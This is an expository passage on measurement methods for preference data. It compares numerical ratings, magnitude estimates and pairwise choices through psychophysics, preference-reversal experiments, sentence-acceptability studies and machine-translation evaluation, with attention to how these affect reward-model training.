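The size of a gap on a choice scale depends on judgement noise, so how choices relate to magnitude estimates depends on how the noise changes as items get stronger. Under *Ekman's law*, named after the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman, the noise grows in proportion to the magnitude. If impressions of an item of magnitude 10 vary by about 5, impressions of an item of magnitude 20 vary by about 10. This is Weber's law with felt magnitude in place of physical intensity.

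The logarithm follows in two steps. At magnitude ψ the noise is cψ, so a small increase dψ is worth dψ/(cψ) units of noise. Adding up these increases from ψ_A to ψ_B gives

distance = (1/c) ln(ψ_B / ψ_A)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The distance on the choice scale depends only on the ratio of the two magnitudes, so every doubling adds the same amount.

Predicting win rates takes a fuller model, in which the logarithm of the impression follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ. Thurstone's formula for independent, equally noisy impressions then gives

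P(B over A) = Φ(ln(ψ_B / ψ_A) / (√2 σ))

Suppose three responses have magnitudes of 10, 20 and 40, and σ is 0.5. About two thirds of the impressions of the middle response fall between 12 and 33. When 10 is compared with 20, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.693. Dividing by √2 × 0.5 gives 0.98, so the stronger response wins 84% of the time. The ratio of 40 to 20 is also 2, so the win rate is the same, although the difference has grown from 10 to 20.

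The table compares this with constant noise, set at 7.2 so that the first row comes out the same.

| Magnitudes | Gap | Ratio | Win rate if noise grows with magnitude | Win rate if noise is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 20 and 40 | 20 | 2 | 84% | 97.5% |
| 10 and 40 | 30 | 4 | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With constant noise, a choice scale would reproduce the numerical gaps. With proportional noise, it squeezes the upper part of the scale.

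Eisler (1965), in *The Connection Between Magnitude and Discrimination Scales*, proved that choices alone cannot distinguish Thurstone's Case V, with constant noise, from a version with proportional noise that he called Case VI. The larger of two impressions also has the larger logarithm, so taking logarithms never changes which one is chosen. For example, magnitudes of 10, 20 and 40 with proportional noise produce the same choices as magnitudes of 1, 2 and 3 with constant noise. Distinguishing the two cases requires another kind of judgement, and if that judgement is a number, Shepard's objection applies again.

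Green and Luce asked people to assign numbers to the loudness of a tone and found that the standard deviation of the answers, divided by their average, was nearly constant over a wide range of intensities. Ekman's law predicts this, but it would also happen if the impression itself had constant noise and people reported it on an exponential scale. This ambiguity matters less for comparing methods than for a theory of sensation, because under either explanation, choices based on those impressions would give a scale that is logarithmic in the reported numbers.

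### Tests with lights, sounds and tastes

Zhou and colleagues propose a way for the laws of Fechner, Weber and Stevens all to hold. They assume that average ratings reflect the average impression, and that a person's sensitivity to a small change in the stimulus is the rate at which the average impression changes, divided by the noise in the impression. Under Weber's law, sensitivity is proportional to 1/I, where I is the stimulus intensity. Under Stevens's law, the average impression is I^a, which changes at the rate aI^(a−1). For any exponent a, both laws can hold only if the noise is proportional to I^a, and therefore to the average impression, which is Ekman's law. Adding up the sensitivity over intensity gives Fechner's logarithm.

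They then tested a broader version of the idea on published data for sweetness, saltiness, the loudness of white noise, the loudness of a pure tone and visual contrast. For each, they fitted a curve to the discrimination thresholds, combined it with an assumption about noise, and compared the predicted magnitudes with people's average ratings. The best assumption, borrowed from recordings of nerve cells, was that noise grows in proportion to the impression when the impression is strong and more slowly when it is weak. This assumption predicted the ratings well in all five cases.

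Purely proportional noise did worse, in general worse even than constant noise. So the simple logarithm is at best an approximation for stronger stimuli. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because Zhou and colleagues adjusted three parameters to fit the ratings they were predicting. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the fitted noise parameter ranged from 0.001 to 58 across the five data sets.

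Because of the response transformation, Aguilar and colleagues also reject the assumption that average ratings show the average impression. They prefer a version of difference scaling that shows three stimuli at a time instead of four. Another advantage of the method, according to *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, is that it can produce a scale for one person without repeating the same question many times.

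Zhou and colleagues had suggested that difference scaling also measures only summed sensitivity, in which case it could not help. Aguilar and colleagues tested this by simulating experiments of 1,200 trials each, using observers with known scales. Some observers had a logarithmic scale with constant noise and others had power-law scales with proportional noise, chosen so that all were equally good at telling stimuli apart. Difference scaling recovered the straight and flattening curves with an average error of at most about 6% of the scale's length, but its error reached 16% for the most steeply accelerating curve with the most noise.

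The simulation shows that difference scaling can separate cases that discrimination cannot. It doesn't show that people behave like the simulated observers, which subtracted one impression from another. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) raises the possibility that a large difference looks smaller than the sum of the small differences inside it. If so, neither Fechner's sum nor the usual form of difference scaling would correctly measure the difference between items that are far apart.

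Experiments with people have given mixed results. *A common signal detection model accounts for both perception and discrimination* (Devinck and Knoblauch, 2012) measured the watercolour effect, an illusion in which colour seems to spread from a thin outline into the area it encloses. A scale built from judgements of clearly visible differences also predicted how well people could tell the stimuli apart. Shooner and Mullen (2022) found a similar match for contrast, but only after they adjusted the amount of noise in one of the tasks. Other attempts to link the two kinds of judgement have failed. Aguilar and colleagues know of one recent experiment that compared direct numerical judgements of colour appearance with a method related to difference scaling, and the results were similar. They still want an experiment that uses ratings, difference scaling and discrimination on the same stimuli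 in a case where ratings and difference scaling disagree.

### Tests on matters of taste

Researchers can compare a scale built from numbers with one built from choices even for things like paintings, which have no physical intensity to plot a power law against. Ekman and Künnapas published such comparisons for aesthetic value in 1962, and *A metric for the social consensus* (Stevens, 1966) reviewed the measurement of attitudes.

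Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had the same people use both methods. In their first experiment, 144 people rated 20 abstract paintings from −10 ("totally dislike") to 10 ("totally like"), chose the one they liked better in all 190 pairs, and then rated the paintings again. In the second, 196 people judged photographs of 20 faces, and about half skipped the first round of ratings. Kattner and Gast used the choices to estimate each item's worth (w in the Bradley–Terry model) and looked for the curve linking worth to the average rating.

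The curve was logarithmic and explained 89% of the variation in the paintings' average ratings before the choices and 97% afterwards. For the faces, the figures were 93% and 98%. The fit may have improved because making 190 comparisons taught people the range of the items and helped them spread out their ratings. The faces needed a more complicated choice model that treated the gender of the face as a separate quality. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model did fit when Kattner and Gast analysed male and female participants separately, so at least part of the problem came from pooling people with different tastes.

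The ratio of two paintings' worths is only the odds that one is chosen over the other. Kattner and Gast instead treat the worths as the true amounts of liking. They infer that people liked the best painting more than 16 times as much as the worst, and conclude that ratings cannot be taken at face value. Odds of 16.6 to 1 predict that 94% of people would choose the best painting over the worst, and 137 of the 144 people did. Halving the judgement noise would raise the ratio to about 275 without changing how much anyone liked either painting.

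The logarithm of the worth is the score r that a reward model learns. On this scale, the distances from ratings matched those from choices almost perfectly, apart from the units. This fits the theory, since category ratings and choice scales are both roughly logarithmic in magnitude. Open-ended magnitude estimates should therefore differ from choices in their distances even when both methods work as intended, while ratings on a closed scale may not.

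However, even the most one-sided pair of paintings divided people 95% to 5%, so the experiment had no unanimous pairs, where choices give the least information about distance. Eisler found that category ratings and Case V scales can also differ because inconsistency in one person's judgments and disagreement between people change with magnitude in different ways. If each person judges a bad response consistently but people disagree widely about a good one, ratings and pooled choices will stretch different parts of the scale.

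### Scales without a zero

"Twice as loud" has a meaning because silence is zero loudness, but helpfulness has no such zero point. If a useless answer were scored zero, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller would need a score below zero, and magnitude estimation does not allow negative numbers.

Suppose one annotator sets zero at a useless answer and scores three responses 10, 20 and 40. Another sets zero at a harmful answer 10 units lower and scores the same responses 20, 30 and 50. They agree on every difference, but the ratios between successive scores are 2 and 2 for the first annotator and 1.5 and about 1.7 for the second. Taking logarithms therefore gives equal gaps for the first annotator and unequal gaps for the second. The predicted relation between scores and choices depends on where zero is set, which neither annotator could justify.

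Linguists have met this problem when asking people how acceptable a sentence sounds. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a reanalysis of about 20 experiments, argues that people asked for ratios have to invent a zero, so their numbers are stable at most for one person and one reference sentence. When the researcher repeated an experiment with a different reference, the first set of results did not predict the second. People also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable, which suggests that they were sorting sentences into good and bad as well as estimating how acceptable they were.

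Printing a zero on the scale does not solve this. Kattner and Gast labelled the middle of their scale "neutral", yet the average rating of the same paintings rose from −0.32 to 0.56 between the two rounds of an experiment that took about 12 minutes. The difference in quality between two responses does have a natural zero, because they can be equally good. Asking how much better one response is than another, as Whitfill and Slocum do with their question about payment, therefore avoids the need for a zero when rating each response, though people may still use the numbers differently.

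### Same order, different distances

For one person with stable impressions, the theory predicts that numbers and choices will put items in the same order. The response transformation preserves order as long as larger impressions always get larger numbers, and taking logarithms preserves it too. Any disagreement about the order must then come from noise, unequal noise across items, or a change in what the person is judging.

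Averaging over people can break this agreement even without any noise. Say two annotators rate response A at 6 and response B at 5, while a third rates A at 1 and B at 5. B has the higher average, 5 against 4.3. Each annotator chooses the response they rated higher, so A wins two choices out of three. The third annotator's strong dislike of A pulls down its average but counts as only one vote.

The logarithm suggests converting distances between the two scales with a curve that links ratings to choice scores, like the one Kattner and Gast found. This works only if noise depends on the strength of the items and not on which items people compare. The paintings were separate works, but two chatbot responses can share nearly all their text, and choices then exaggerate a small difference in quality, such as one caused by a spelling mistake. This can happen anywhere along the scale, whether the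 rest of the answer is excellent or dangerous, so no single curve can correct it.

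## Decision experiments: rating one option higher and choosing the other

Around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic designed pairs of gambles that they expected people to rank differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. They had found in earlier work that people pricing a gamble attend mostly to the amount they could win, while people choosing between gambles attend mostly to the chances of winning. Someone offered a likely small prize and an unlikely large one might therefore choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

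### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. People first picked the bet they would rather play in each of several pairs, and later priced each bet on its own. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings per play are almost the same, at $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

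| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price | Lowest to sell | Highest to buy | Lowest to sell |
| Bets played for money | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the safe bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Priced the safe bet higher | 12% | 39% | 30% |
| Reversals after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Reversals after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

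In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Their selling prices averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth for long shots and 7 cents less for safe bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. A near-certain $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a one-in-three chance of $16 should be priced three quarters below the prize, and people took off too little.

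The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features of a bet affected choices and which affected prices. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time otherwise. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes was correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55) but not with how many chose the safe bet (−0.03).

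The experiments with bets, however, compared choices with prices, not ratings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, recount that people's ratings of how attractive a gamble was depended mainly on the probabilities, just as their choices did. A 1-to-7 rating might therefore well have agreed with the choices. The usual explanation for the reversals is *compatibility*, meaning that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, so a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prize. Few chatbot responses contain a dollar amount, so the size of the reversals with bets is a poor guide to how often ratings and choices of responses will conflict.

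Economists had reason to doubt the result because their theory of choice assumes that a person's order of preference stays the same however the question is asked. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". One suspicion was that people answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. But reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015), and Grether and Plott found them stronger with real incentives.

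That last finding depends on how one counts reversals. The usual rate is a percentage of the people who chose the safe bet, and incentives can change how many people choose it. Suppose 50 people in 100 choose the safe bet and 28 of them reverse by pricing the long shot higher, a rate of 56%. If incentives lead only 36 people to choose the safe bet and 25 of them reverse, the rate rises to 69% even though fewer people reversed. The finding that incentives do not eliminate reversals is more secure. It fits the psychologists' third experiment, in which people played the bets for money, and the reversals Lichtenstein and Slovic found among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

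### Could random error produce the reversals?

Noise alone would cause some reversals even if prices and choices measured exactly the same thing. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer option A to option B, and each person names the wrong option with probability r when choosing. Then

share choosing A = ½ + (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

The same formula applies to prices or ratings, with a different error rate, s, in place of r. As long as both error rates are below one half, error moves each share towards 50% but not past it, so both shares stay on the same side of 50% as p. Random error of this kind therefore cannot produce a result where most people choose A but most give B the higher number.

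Reversals that run mostly in one direction are weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer A, choices are free of error, and ratings put the wrong option first 30% of the time. Then 27% of people will choose A and rate B higher, and only 3% will do the opposite. The reversals run nine to one even though the two methods differ only in noise and most people favor A under both (90% of choices and 66% of ratings).

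In all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the two shares fell on opposite sides of 50%. In the first, though, the share choosing the safe bet was 51%, so the students might have been indifferent and picked at random. Random picks combined with careful prices would give nearly the same totals.

Several details count against this. The students marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Those who chose the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't. Students priced the safe bet higher 17% of the time when they had chosen it and 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot, so the choices were not random. Lichtenstein and Slovic also fitted the error model to all four combinations of choice and price and solved for p. In every experiment, p(1 − p) had to be about 0.27 or more to fit the data, but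 it cannot exceed 0.25 for any share p.

The third experiment also had people choose and price everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. In a published interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a student who chose the safe bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time but always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550.

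Such a pattern can cost money. At his final prices, the student should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then have lost 150 points and have no bet, and the experimenter could start again. The reversals weren't slips, but nine of the 11 people who had reversed in the third experiment changed an answer when Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed them. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three only after the experimenter took them through this cycle of trades. The other two refused to change anything.

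The error model assumes that an error is equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. That is doubtful for prices, because a careless price for the long shot can go as high as $16, while probably no one would ask much more than $4 for the safe bet. One-sided errors could raise the long shot's price without any change in what people value. Ratings have a related problem near the top of a closed scale, where errors can only go down. Collins and James attribute reversals jointly to the way people answer and to randomness in their choices.

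### Weights that depend on the question

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) offered a more general account, in which people weight an option's qualities differently depending on how they have to answer. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a problem from that study about two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A.

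Other people did a *matching* task. They saw the same table with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally good. For example, if someone answered that A would need a technical score of 90 to match B, they preferred B, because A's actual score was 86. The answers typically implied a preference for B.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained this with the *prominence principle*, that people give the most important quality more weight when choosing than when matching. People need a reason for a choice, and "better at the main part of the job" is a good one. In matching, they have to work out how many points of one quality make up for a point of the other, so they pay more attention to the less important quality.

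A simple model shows how this reverses a preference between two chatbot responses. Let each response have a score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and another for fluency, and let w be the weight on accuracy:

value = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × fluency

Response A is accurate but plain, scoring 9 for accuracy and 5 for fluency. Response B reads well but contains an error, scoring 5 for accuracy and 8 for fluency. If accuracy gets 60% of the weight, A totals 7.4 and B 6.2. If it gets 40%, A totals 6.6 and B 6.8. A leads by 4 on accuracy and trails by 3 on fluency, so the two tie when the weight on accuracy, w, satisfies 4w = 3(1 − w), which gives w = 3/7, or about 43%. A judge who gives accuracy 60% of the weight when choosing and 40% when rating will always choose A but rate B higher, even with no noise in their judgments.

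The quality a judge thinks matters most determines which response does better under choice than under rating. A judge who cares most about accuracy should favour the more accurate response more strongly when choosing than when rating. If the request is for a bedtime story, charm might matter most, and choosing would then favour the more charming response.

Not every task that yields a number behaves like matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), cited by Hsee and colleagues, argued that people give the main quality extra weight in qualitative tasks, including judgements of how strongly they prefer an option. On that view, an annotator who marks "A is much better" weighs qualities in much the same way as someone choosing between the options.

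Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) argued that people combine information by different rules when rating gambles than when pricing them, rather than changing only the weights. For example, someone might multiply the prize by the chance of winning to price a gamble, but add separate impressions of the two to rate it. If they are right, no pair of weights will describe both tasks, although the order of preference can still reverse between them.

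### Judging alone and judging side by side

Choices and matching both use joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues review an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) that compared joint with separate evaluation of ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave $600 to the person answering and $800 to the neighbour, and another gave each $500. When people saw both settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. Because the two majorities favoured opposite settlements, random error with a fixed rate for each task cannot explain the difference.

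That experiment changed both the presentation and the form of the answer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the form constant by asking everyone how much they would pay. One study used two CD players. The first held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the second held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Hsee told all 202 students that lower distortion meant better sound. Some saw both players and others saw only one. Half also learned that distortion in most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%.

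| Told the usual range of distortion | Presentation | Price for the better-sounding player | Price for the larger player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who weren't given the range offered more for the better-sounding player when they saw both players, but more for the one that held more discs when they saw only one. Students who were given the range offered more for the better-sounding player in both cases. Hsee explains this with the *evaluability hypothesis*, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is good, so the distortion figure hardly affects their offer unless they have a second player or a stated range to compare it with.

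Hsee could also create a reversal by adding information. In another study, students priced televisions described by two unexplained numbers, one for picture clarity and one for the warranty. The set with the clearer picture got the higher average price whether students saw one set or both. Hsee then told them that the warranty figure was a number of months. The set with the longer warranty now got the higher average price when students saw only one set, while the set with the clearer picture still got the higher price when they saw both. The price gap between sets seen alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the change between the two presentations was.

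Hsee and colleagues measured the effect of a missing comparison more directly by asking 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. When students knew only that higher scores were better, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 increased the average rating only from 5.1 to 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the same change increased the average rating from 3.0 to 8.3. The rating scale was the same in both cases, so the gap between two ratings partly reflects what the rater knows about the range of quality.

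People rating options separately can even give a higher rating to an option that is worse in every useful respect. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one set of dishes at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and some broken ones. The order reversed when people saw the sets together. Similarly, a rater scoring responses separately could rate a long response below a shorter one because of a visible mistake, even though the long response contains everything useful in the shorter one.

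### Answer format and presentation

The two-quality model can represent both causes. *Answer format* (whether the judge picks an option or gives a number) changes the weight w. *Presentation* (whether the judge sees the options together or separately) changes how much of the accuracy difference the judge perceives.

Suppose the error in response B is a wrong date that few readers would notice unless another response gave a different one. A reader who sees each response alone assumes that both are roughly average in accuracy, so A's accuracy seems to be 7.5 instead of 9, and B's 6.5 instead of 5. The accuracy gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, while fluency is as easy to judge as before. The table shows which response wins, and by how much, when accuracy has a weight of 60% in picks and 40% in numerical ratings.

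| | Side by side | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one | A by 1.2 | B by 0.6 |
| Give numbers | B by 0.2 | B by 1.4 |

To choose between responses shown separately, the judge reads them at different times and then says which was better. Ordinary choices belong in the top left cell and ordinary ratings in the bottom right. These cells differ in both task and presentation, so comparing only those two can't show which change caused the reversal. With these invented numbers, either change alone reverses the order. If the weight for numbers were 50% instead of 40%, A would still win side by side, by 0.5, and only the change of presentation would reverse the order.

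Hsee's experiments compare cells in the same row, since everyone named a price, and show that presentation alone can reverse a preference. Matching and choice compare cells in the same column, as does an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson (1997) that Hsee and colleagues describe. People saw several products together and either chose one or rated how likely they were to buy each. Choosers favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, and raters favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling people the range of microwave prices did not reduce the effect, so difficulty judging prices probably did not cause it. The experiment is similar to comparing ratings and choices of chatbot responses, and it shows that the two methods can disagree even when people see the options side by side.

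Whether people see the bets separately or in pairs may explain more of the original reversal than Lichtenstein and Slovic thought. Their participants always chose between two bets but priced them one at a time, so the task and the presentation changed together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) varied the two independently. In both choosing and pricing, people preferred the riskier gambles when they judged them separately and the less risky ones when they judged them in pairs. The classic reversal disappeared when the presentation was held constant. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants had given a similar explanation, saying that a bet's worth changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

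That result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ratings of single gambles follow the probabilities while prices follow the prizes. That finding suggests that format has an effect, as do the experiments with job candidates and microwaves. Format probably matters less for gambles than the 1971 experiments suggested, but it does affect other kinds of decision.

Evaluability fits the orange-peeling case fairly well. A rater can check a word limit or a missing blank without seeing another response, whereas "boring" is easier to judge by comparison. In this case, comparison favoured the response that broke more of the rules. Raters who see responses side by side give more weight to whatever is hard to judge alone, which may be a factual error in one pair and entertainment value in another. Hsee and colleagues quote a more hopeful prediction by Marsh (1984). Students had rated slick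 lecturers with little to say above dull ones who covered the material in depth, and Marsh expected direct comparison to make the students notice the difference in content.

Neither joint nor separate evaluation is always better. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, without the other pair, the shopper can't hear the advantage but sees the ugliness every day. Hsee and colleagues recommend joint evaluation for finding the objectively best option but allow that separate evaluation may predict enjoyment better. People usually read a chatbot's answer on its own too, so separate ratings may better predict how much they will like it. But the reader's satisfaction is the wrong target for errors such as a wrong painkiller dose, which does the same harm whether or not the reader notices it.

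In practice, the difference between separate and joint evaluation is a matter of degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. An annotator who rates five responses to the same prompt in a row is therefore partway to joint evaluation, even with only one response on the screen at a time.

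## Same-item experiments on sentences, translations and images

Researchers designed most of the decision problems in the previous section to produce reversals, so the results don't show how often ratings and choices disagree on ordinary material. Finding that out requires testing a large and varied set of items with both methods, as linguists have done with sentences. Many theories of grammar depend on contrasts between two similar sentences, only one of which sounds natural, and for decades the linguist who wrote the sentences was often the only judge.

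### Three hundred sentences and four tasks

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) used 150 pairs of sentences based on contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Linguists had marked one sentence in each pair as acceptable and the other as unacceptable or doubtful. About 530 people recruited online judged random subsets of the 300 sentences, and each person did one rating task and one choice task.

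In the ordinary rating task, people clicked one of five buttons between "Bad" and "Good". In magnitude estimation, they gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence ("Who said that my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?") with a value of 100. One choice task showed the two sentences of a matched pair, and the other showed two sentences picked at random from all 300. Both allowed the answer "equally acceptable". The random pairs linked every sentence to many others, so Langsford and colleagues could fit a Thurstone model and place all 300 on one scale. Matched pairs can't provide such a scale because people never compare sentences from different pairs.

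Correlations between scores derived from different answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. The highest was between the ratings and the Thurstone scale, although different people had supplied the two sets of judgements. It was about as high as the correlation between two groups using the same method, so changing the method added almost no disagreement. Because the correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, this is evidence that the methods agree on the distances between items as well as their order. Kattner and Gast similarly found a near-perfect match between ratings of paintings and the logarithm of their worths.

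Including both acceptable and unacceptable sentences makes high correlations easier to get. Suppose the average acceptable sentence is three standard deviations better than the average unacceptable one. Two methods that both separated the groups, but had uncorrelated scores within each group, would still have an overall correlation of 0.69. To reach 0.95, they would need a correlation of about 0.84 within each group. The mix of sentences alone therefore doesn't easily explain the result for ratings and the Thurstone scale, but a correlation near the bottom of the range, such as 0.74, could occur even if the methods disagreed a lot about sentences of similar quality.

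Langsford and colleagues also tested how repeatable each method's scores were. Some people judged the same sentences again after a short unrelated task, and a separate group judged the sentences once. Matched pairs gave the most repeatable scores, followed by ratings. Magnitude estimates and raw win rates from random pairs were the least repeatable. A sentence's raw win rate depends on which sentences it is compared with, and the Thurstone model largely corrected for this. Magnitude estimates became noticeably less repeatable when different people gave them, but adjusting for each person's average and spread removed much of this loss. People apparently differed more in how they used the numbers than in how they perceived the sentences.

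The table shows the results of a statistical test on each of the 150 contrasts. A result counts as changed if one test found a clear winner and the other did not.

| Measure | No clear winner | Result changed, same people | Result changed, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Ratings | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Random pairs, Thurstone scale | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Magnitude estimates, adjusted for each person | 35 | 15 | 21 |
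| Magnitude estimates, unadjusted | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Random pairs, raw win rates | 49 | 26 | 27 |

Matched pairs were the most sensitive by a wide margin, with about the same number of judgments as the ratings. Each contrast got about 36 choices, and each of its two sentences got about 18 ratings. A likely reason is that sentences that share most of their words produce correlated impressions, which makes direct comparisons more consistent.

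### When matched pairs contradict the experts

On 14 of the 150 contrasts (9.3%), people who saw matched pairs significantly preferred the sentence that linguists had marked as worse. None of the other measures produced more than two such reversals. Langsford and colleagues think most of the 14 are real but tiny differences that the other tasks were too insensitive to detect, since the other measures mostly showed no clear preference for either sentence in these pairs. Each contrast was tested with only one pair, so even a real difference could be specific to those two sentences.

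In other cases, seeing the sentences together may have changed what people were judging. One pair was "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green". The linguists' theory favours the first, as did results from tasks that did not show the two together. People who saw them side by side preferred the second. Langsford and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison drew attention to the only word that differed, so people responded to the familiar link between leaves and green. Joint evaluation made an irrelevant feature more prominent here, whereas in Hsee's experiments it helped people judge a relevant one.

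The example is suggestive, but although the first group preferred "green" in both rounds of judgements, a new group had no clear preference. In smaller samples, matched pairs were also the only measure that sometimes gave significant results in opposite directions. Langsford and colleagues recommend testing several pairs of sentences for each contrast, because an accident of wording such as "leaves green" is unlikely to recur in all of them.

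### Whether free numbers carry more information

Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace brought magnitude estimation from psychophysics to sentence judgments in 1996, arguing that yes-or-no answers and fixed scales lose information about degrees of acceptability. Dillon and Wagers (2019) recount in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory* that they had people express acceptability both as numbers and as line lengths, with very similar results. This suggests people were reporting a stable impression, but it doesn't show that "twice as acceptable" meant twice as much of anything, since cross-modality matching also works when impressions are logarithmic. Acceptability also has no zero point, and the linguist Jon Sprouse found in 2011 that the order in which people apply "twice" and "three times" matters when they judge sentences, which it usually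 doesn't for loudness.

Weskott and Fanselow, in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, tested whether letting people choose their own numbers yields more information in practice. They used German sentences with the object either in its usual place after the subject or before it. One group of 48 people judged the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable and also rated them from 1 to 7, with two weeks between the sessions. Another 48 gave yes-or-no judgements and magnitude estimates. For each method, they calculated how much of the variation in the average scores came from word order. They reasoned that this share should be higher for a more informative method.

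With direct objects, word order explained 95% of the variation in both sets of yes-or-no answers, 96% in the 7-point ratings and 98% in the magnitude estimates. With indirect objects, the figures were 91% and 83% for the two sets of yes-or-no answers, 92% for ratings and 96% for magnitude estimates. Magnitude estimation had the highest figure both times, but by too little to support the claim that linguists need it.

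When Weskott and Fanselow split each group in half, the figures for the 7-point ratings changed by no more than 3 percentage points, while those for magnitude estimates fell by 9 to 26 points. They took this as a sign of extra noise in free numbers. But in one half of the magnitude-estimation group, the figures for the same people's yes-or-no answers fell even further, by 37 and 40 points, so some of the instability probably came from who was in the group. The lower repeatability in Langsford and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that free numbers add noise.

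Linguists sometimes need to know how much better one type of sentence is than another. Dillon and Wagers conclude from comparisons that the methods usually agree on which type is better but can't settle by how much. The size of the difference matters, for instance, when linguists test whether moving a question word out of certain clauses, called islands, makes a sentence worse than the two difficulties involved would predict separately. They test this by subtracting one difference in acceptability from another. If the low categories on a rating scale each cover a narrower range of acceptability than the high ones, the same loss of acceptability lowers the rating by more points among bad sentences than among good ones. The ratings can then show an extra penalty that doesn't exist. Dillon and Wagers report that the island effect remains in an analysis that allows for this.

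### Machine translation

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces how evaluation methods have changed at WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. In 2006, judges rated fluency and accuracy on 5-point scales. The organisers soon asked judges to rank five translations of the same text instead, hoping for better agreement. By 2016 they were using *direct assessment*, in which judges score translations from 0 to 100. That method needs at least 15 judgements per item to be reliable, and as the systems improved, it began to score excellent human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced a method in which experts mark each error and its severity, and a formula converts the errors into a score.

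Song and colleagues compared three ways for professional translators to judge news translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two translations was better, with options for "much better" and "about the same". The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

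Like the table in the previous section, the design separates presentation from answer format. The first two tasks differ only in presentation, and the last two only in answer format. For each pair of translations, Song and colleagues checked whether two tasks gave the same result, counting ties. The tasks agreed on 63% of pairs when only the presentation changed, 63% when only the answer format changed, and 55% when both changed. Given how often each task produced ties, two unrelated methods would agree about 40% of the time, so 55% is not much. But nobody repeated the same task to measure its noise, and the translators marked single translations a year before they did the other two tasks, so the disagreement can't all be attributed to the methods.

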